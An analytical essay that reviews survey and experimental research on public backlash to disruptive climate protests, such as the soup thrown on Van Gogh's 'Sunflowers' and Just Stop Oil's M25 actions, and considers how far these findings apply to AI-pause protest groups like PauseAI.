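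The authorities soon imposed harsher penalties. In January 2024 Italy introduced fines of €10,000 to €60,000 for defacing cultural property. Riposte Alimentaire, a French group, stopped its high-profile protests that October, and Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would do the same. Just Stop Oil said it had won its demand for an end to new oil and gas licences, but Green European Journal's *Climate activism in museums* also mentions a series of prison sentences for the group's members.

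### Why people hated it so much

*On Art and the Limits of Dissent* (Araya López and Davis, 2024) examined 42 climate protests in museums in Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia between 2022 and 2024 to find out why they were so unpopular. A common criticism was that the activists were irrational. The judge in the *Sunflowers* case called the soup-throwing "criminally idiotic".

The two researchers also commissioned a YouGov poll that asked 2,048 people in Britain about 15 kinds of climate protest. People considered throwing food at paintings the least justifiable, according to the University of Bristol's *Why climate activists keep targeting art galleries*. They judged it more harshly than sabotaging pipelines or damaging private jets, although the food had mostly landed on glass.

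Araya López and Davis explain this with terror management theory, which holds that people cope with knowing they will die partly by feeling part of a culture that will outlast them. An attack on a masterpiece threatens that comfort, even if the masterpiece survives. The theory fits the poll, but so does the simpler explanation that people love the paintings and didn't trust the activists to be careful with them. Directors of 92 museums similarly said in a joint statement that the activists underestimated how fragile the works were.

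### What soup has to do with oil

Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the soup protest made no sense. In TIME (2022) he contrasted it with the sit-ins at segregated lunch counters, where protesters sat in the place that refused to serve them. He couldn't tell whom the soup was aimed at, and wondered if the answer was a pun on oil paintings. Mann also worried that most people would see only a photograph and a headline. *The New York Times* didn't mention that the painting was unharmed until the end of the sixth paragraph.

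The activists did explain their protest. In the gallery Plummer asked, "What is worth more, art or life?" The question is shocking only if people treasure the artwork. Plummer also said that millions of hungry families could not afford the fuel to heat a tin of soup. Common Dreams (2022) quoted one activist: "We can't afford new oil and gas". So the soup stood for hunger, which was partly caused by expensive fuel, and the remedy was to stop looking for more of that fuel.

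This argument is coherent, and it gives the soup some action logic for people who hear the speech. The photograph doesn't convey the argument, so the soup has almost no action logic for people who see only the picture. Mann was therefore wrong to call the protest pointless, but right about what most people would see.

Later research on Just Stop Oil suggests that few people understood its demand. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports that, of 250 people asked about the group in July 2023, 83 per cent had heard of it, but only 17 people, or 7 per cent, could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The sample was not representative, and the test was fairly strict, because people had to say that the group opposed new oil and gas projects rather than all use of fossil fuels. The group's name did not help,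 since it sounds like a demand to stop using oil at once. PauseAI's name conveys its demand much better.

Reporters also gave the activists less space to explain themselves over time. In a sample of 60 articles, the share that quoted activists roughly halved between April 2022, when the group was new, and June 2023. Even the left-leaning *Guardian*, which clearly stated the group's demand in 19 of the 27 articles that mentioned the group in April 2022, did so in only 2 of 34 in June 2023.

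In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion held a march in London at least a hundred times as big as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, yet Just Stop Oil's small disruptive actions got more newspaper coverage that month.

Mann advised activists to pick targets that make more sense, such as fossil fuel companies, but one experiment suggests this might not make people like them more. Nylund and colleagues told some participants that protesters had blockaded and spray-painted a fossil fuel company's headquarters, and told others that they had done the same to a shopping centre or department store. Anthropocene reports that the target made no difference to how participants judged the protesters. Nylund suggested that participants may have seen the company's employees as ordinary people, much like shoppers. AI groups that protest outside OpenAI have chosen a target that makes their complaint clear, but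 they can't assume that the public will judge them less harshly as a result.

### The 46 per cent who said they were put off

The best-known figure cited against these protests comes from a survey of 1,031 American adults a week after activists threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. Patterson and Mann's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* reports that 46 per cent said such actions decreased their support for efforts to address climate change, 40 per cent said the actions had no effect on their support, and 13 per cent said they increased it. Yahoo News' *Activist attacks on famous paintings decrease support for addressing climate change* (2022) presented this as a finding about the protests' effect on public opinion.

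Patterson and Mann's survey asked people to work out for themselves how their support had changed, rather than measuring the change. Measuring it would require asking the same people about climate action before and after a protest, or comparing people who heard about the protest with similar people who didn't. Few people can answer the survey's question accurately, because they would have to know what they would have thought if two protesters had not thrown soup at a painting.

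Some respondents may also have chosen "it decreases my support" because they disliked the activists and the survey gave them no separate way to say so. Among Republicans, 69 per cent chose that answer, although many of them probably had little support for climate action to lose. The question also combined art attacks with "shutting down morning commuter traffic", so nobody can tell how much of the negative response was to the art attacks.

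The same survey included a small experiment that tested the effect of reminding people about the protests. Half the participants, chosen at random, read the question about protests before saying whether they believed that burning fossil fuels endangers public health. The other half answered the health question first. The reminder made no statistically significant difference. This is evidence against a large backlash, but someone could become less supportive of a carbon tax without changing their mind about whether fossil fuels endanger health.

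In a second survey of 1,025 people, Patterson and Mann randomly varied whether the question described activists as "damaging" art or "pretending to damage" it. The answers were much the same, which suggests that telling people about the glass protecting the art would do little to improve their opinion of the activists. However, the question still mentioned traffic, and some people may have been thinking mainly about that.

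### Showing people the news and measuring the difference

Mannoni tested the effect of art attacks with an experiment in Italy, where people had seen the most of them. The experiment surveyed 1,004 Italians online in August and September 2024. A randomly chosen group read a real 173-word news agency report, with a photograph, about activists who had thrown soup at the *Mona Lisa* that January. The report called the protest vandalism but also quoted the activists. The control group read nothing about the protest.

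More than four in five of those who read the report disapproved of the protest. Yet they were about as worried about climate change as the control group, and about as willing to join an environmental protest, sign a petition or vote for a green party. Mannoni also gave all participants a one-euro bonus that they could keep or donate to an environmental organisation. They donated €235 in total, and reading the report made no clear difference to whether they donated. The donations are a useful check on the survey answers because they cost people money, although only a euro.

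Small effects could have escaped the experiment. If about 500 people were in each group and half the control group agreed with a statement, the smallest difference that Mannoni had an 80 per cent chance of detecting was:

2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points

The results make it unlikely that one more report of a soup attack drives away a tenth of a cause's supporters, but a loss of two or three points is quite possible. The Italian respondents had also been hearing about these protests for two years. If the first few protests had put people off, both groups would already have been less supportive when the survey began, and the comparison would have missed that effect.

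One of Mannoni's more hopeful results needs caution because the groups it compares are no longer randomly assigned. People who read the report and either endorsed the protest or were unsure about it were more worried about climate change, and more willing to protest, than the control group. Mannoni suggests that the report may have mobilised sympathisers. But people who approve of throwing soup in climate protests were probably more worried to begin with, and the control group included people who would have disapproved.

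Colin Davis, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his students showed people reports that described a protest in more or less hostile terms. The hostile versions reduced support for the protesters but did not affect support for their demands, Davis writes for the university. He found the same for climate, racial justice and abortion protests, with British, American and Polish participants.

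This is strong evidence that the two kinds of support should be measured separately, and it should reassure protesters whose giant-head costumes have been mocked in headlines. The experiments compared different reports of a protest with each other, so they don't show that the protests were harmless. If reading any report of the protest had reduced support for the demand, both groups would have been affected. Davis also says openly that he has taken part in direct action.

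Clara Vandeweerdt, a political scientist, compared people who read a news report about a protest with people who didn't. One report described activists who blocked a Danish road to oppose new motorways, and another described activists who interrupted a televised snooker match in Britain. Readers were 10 to 19 per cent more likely to name climate change as a major issue, according to the University of Copenhagen. But they became slightly less supportive of the activists' demands. People who read about the Danish blockade were more likely to support new motorways. Their general concern about climate change did not change.

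That is a narrow backlash. Attention rose considerably more than support fell, but they are different things, so a group can't simply subtract one from the other. Activists who mainly want people to talk about the climate might accept losing some support for more attention, but that result is worse for activists trying to stop a particular motorway.

In Nylund's larger experiment, people who read about the blockade were more concerned about climate change, and more willing to act, than people who read about a peaceful rally. In both that experiment and a smaller study of 178 Australian psychology students, people disliked the disruptive activists more. Every participant read about a protest, so it is unclear whether concern was also higher than it would have been with no protest.

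### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

A disruptive group can change support for moderate groups with similar aims, which researchers call the radical flank effect. The effect can be positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do.

The best-known evidence from a real protest comes from Just Stop Oil's action on the M25, the motorway that circles London. Between 7 and 10 November 2022, activists climbed the gantries over the road and caused long delays. Police arrested 45 people. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed a representative sample shortly before the protest and again afterwards, with 1,415 people in the final analysis. Support for Friends of the Earth, a large and law-abiding environmental group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature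 Review April 2026* (2026).

The fund, which has given money to disruptive climate groups, converts this rise of 3.3 points into 2.02 million new supporters. That seems too high, since Britain had about 54 million adults at the time and 3.3 per cent of them is about 1.8 million. More importantly, the protest may not have caused the rise. The United Nations climate summit opened in Egypt the day before the activists climbed the first gantry, and two weeks of news about the climate could also have increased support for Friends of the Earth.

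Ostarek and colleagues had some evidence for a link with the protest. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth and support it more. But awareness of the protest was not randomly assigned, and people who followed the news about it probably also saw more news about the summit. The protest may also have reduced support for climate policies among some people. Among those who had identified little with a moderate group at the start, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with lower support for these policies.

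Randomised experiments have produced mixed results. Simpson and colleagues found a small benefit for moderates in their animal-rights experiment. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, which describes the much larger French experiment, reports no such benefit. Berglund and colleagues conclude that "the jury is still out".

### Who loses support, and for how long

Most of these results fit together once they are sorted by what the researchers measured.

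| Opinion measured | Fell | No clear change | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the protesters | French experiment; Nylund's experiments | | |
| Importance of climate change as an issue | | | Motorway and snooker reports; British news articles |
| General concern about climate change | | Italian experiment; motorway and snooker reports; British news articles | Nylund's larger experiment, compared with a peaceful rally |
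| The activists' specific demand | Motorway and snooker reports | Davis's framing experiments | |
| Wider climate policies | French experiment | Italian experiment | British news articles |

People nearly always dislike disruptive activists. They also tend to think more about the activists' issue after reading about the protests, and their general concern about it seldom falls. Findings differ mainly on support for policies, where most of the measured effects are small.

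The French and British results on policy are the hardest to reconcile. The French researchers tested a peaceful march and three more extreme actions, the worst of which was damaging infrastructure, and support fell further as the actions became more extreme. The British trial used 100 real news articles about what disruptive activists had done, so severe damage was probably a smaller part of what people read. The researchers also asked about different policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies in the French study and phasing out new petrol cars in the British one.

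The British gain is also less certain. Vandeweerdt and a colleague compared 2,573 people who had read an article with 649 who had not, and report that policy support was 3 points higher among readers, a difference outside the margin of error. In a simple comparison of two percentages, the margin for groups of that size would be about 4 points either way, so the result presumably depends on a more detailed analysis. The increase in attention to the environment was much clearer. Among people who had not read an article, 13 per cent named the environment as one of the country's main problems, and the figure was 13 points higher among readers.

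A shocking picture can reasonably be expected to do little lasting harm to a well-known cause and some harm to a specific demand. That is much less harm than one would infer from the 46 per cent in the American survey, but it also falls short of the activists' hope that the public will hate them but adopt their policy.

Little is known about how long these effects last, because participants in the experiments were questioned shortly after reading a description or an article. Social Change Lab followed opinion for slightly longer during an earlier round of British protests. It commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, on 29 March, 9 April and 19 April 2022, and found no loss of support for climate policies. Three weeks is still a short time, and other news can easily hide a small change in opinion.

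Polls taken throughout Just Stop Oil's campaign show no lasting damage to the cause. Public worry about climate change remained high from 2021 to 2025, although only 16 per cent of people had a favourable view of the group when Berglund and colleagues asked in 2023. More people supported a ban on new oil and gas licences than opposed it in May 2023, but by July more opposed it, and by February 2025 supporters were ahead again. Most of the change came from Conservative voters while a Conservative government was arguing for new licences, so ministers are more likely to have caused it than the protesters, whose demand few people knew.

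Grant Shapps, then the energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", and politicians cited the group to justify tougher protest laws. Dislike of the activists may not have reduced support for climate action much, but it made the activists easier to punish. In 2023 only 29 per cent of the public thought prison was the right punishment for non-violent but disruptive protest, but in a 2024 poll that named Just Stop Oil, a majority approved of its members' long sentences.

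### How far the comparison holds for AI

In Mannoni's experiment, the best predictor of people's environmental views was whether they placed themselves on the left or the right, which one news report could hardly change. Opinions on pausing AI are less settled, so a stunt might move them further in either direction. The Italian result is therefore less reassuring for PauseAI than for Greenpeace.

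Unsettled opinions about AI could also become partisan. Republicans were far more likely than Democrats to say that disruptive climate protests had put them off. Concern about AI still has prominent supporters on the American right, including the attorney general of Iowa, and a stunt that made a pause in AI development look like a left-wing cause might drive some of them away. This is a guess, but it gives AI groups a reason to care who is photographed with them at joint marches.

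The conditional pause is also a specific demand, and Vandeweerdt found the backlash in opinion on specific demands. If her result applied to AI, a disruptive protest would lead more people to name AI as a major problem and slightly fewer to want companies to stop. The gain in attention might be smaller than for climate, because AI was already in the news every day in late 2026.

Most visual stunts about AI do no damage and delay nobody. A person in a robot suit doesn't threaten an artwork, so there is little reason to expect the disgust that people felt about the soup thrown at *Sunflowers*. The two kinds of protest are too different for that backlash to be a good argument against using giant heads.

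Vandeweerdt says that peaceful protests cause no backlash but barely get any attention, and asks whether activists can raise awareness without being disruptive. Costumes are an obvious candidate, because theatre helped protests get coverage on Belgian television about as much as disruption did, and a costume gives people less to be angry about. But none of the climate experiments tested costumes.

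The radical flank effect is probably the finding that applies least to AI protests. Half of the British public already supported Friends of the Earth before the gantry protests, and the group had been campaigning for about 50 years. PauseAI dates from 2023, and people who have never heard of it can't turn to it as a moderate alternative. It is also moderate mainly in its methods, since it wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI. Someone appalled by Stop AI might find PauseAI's demand much the same and prefer a group that only asks companies to publish their safety tests on time.
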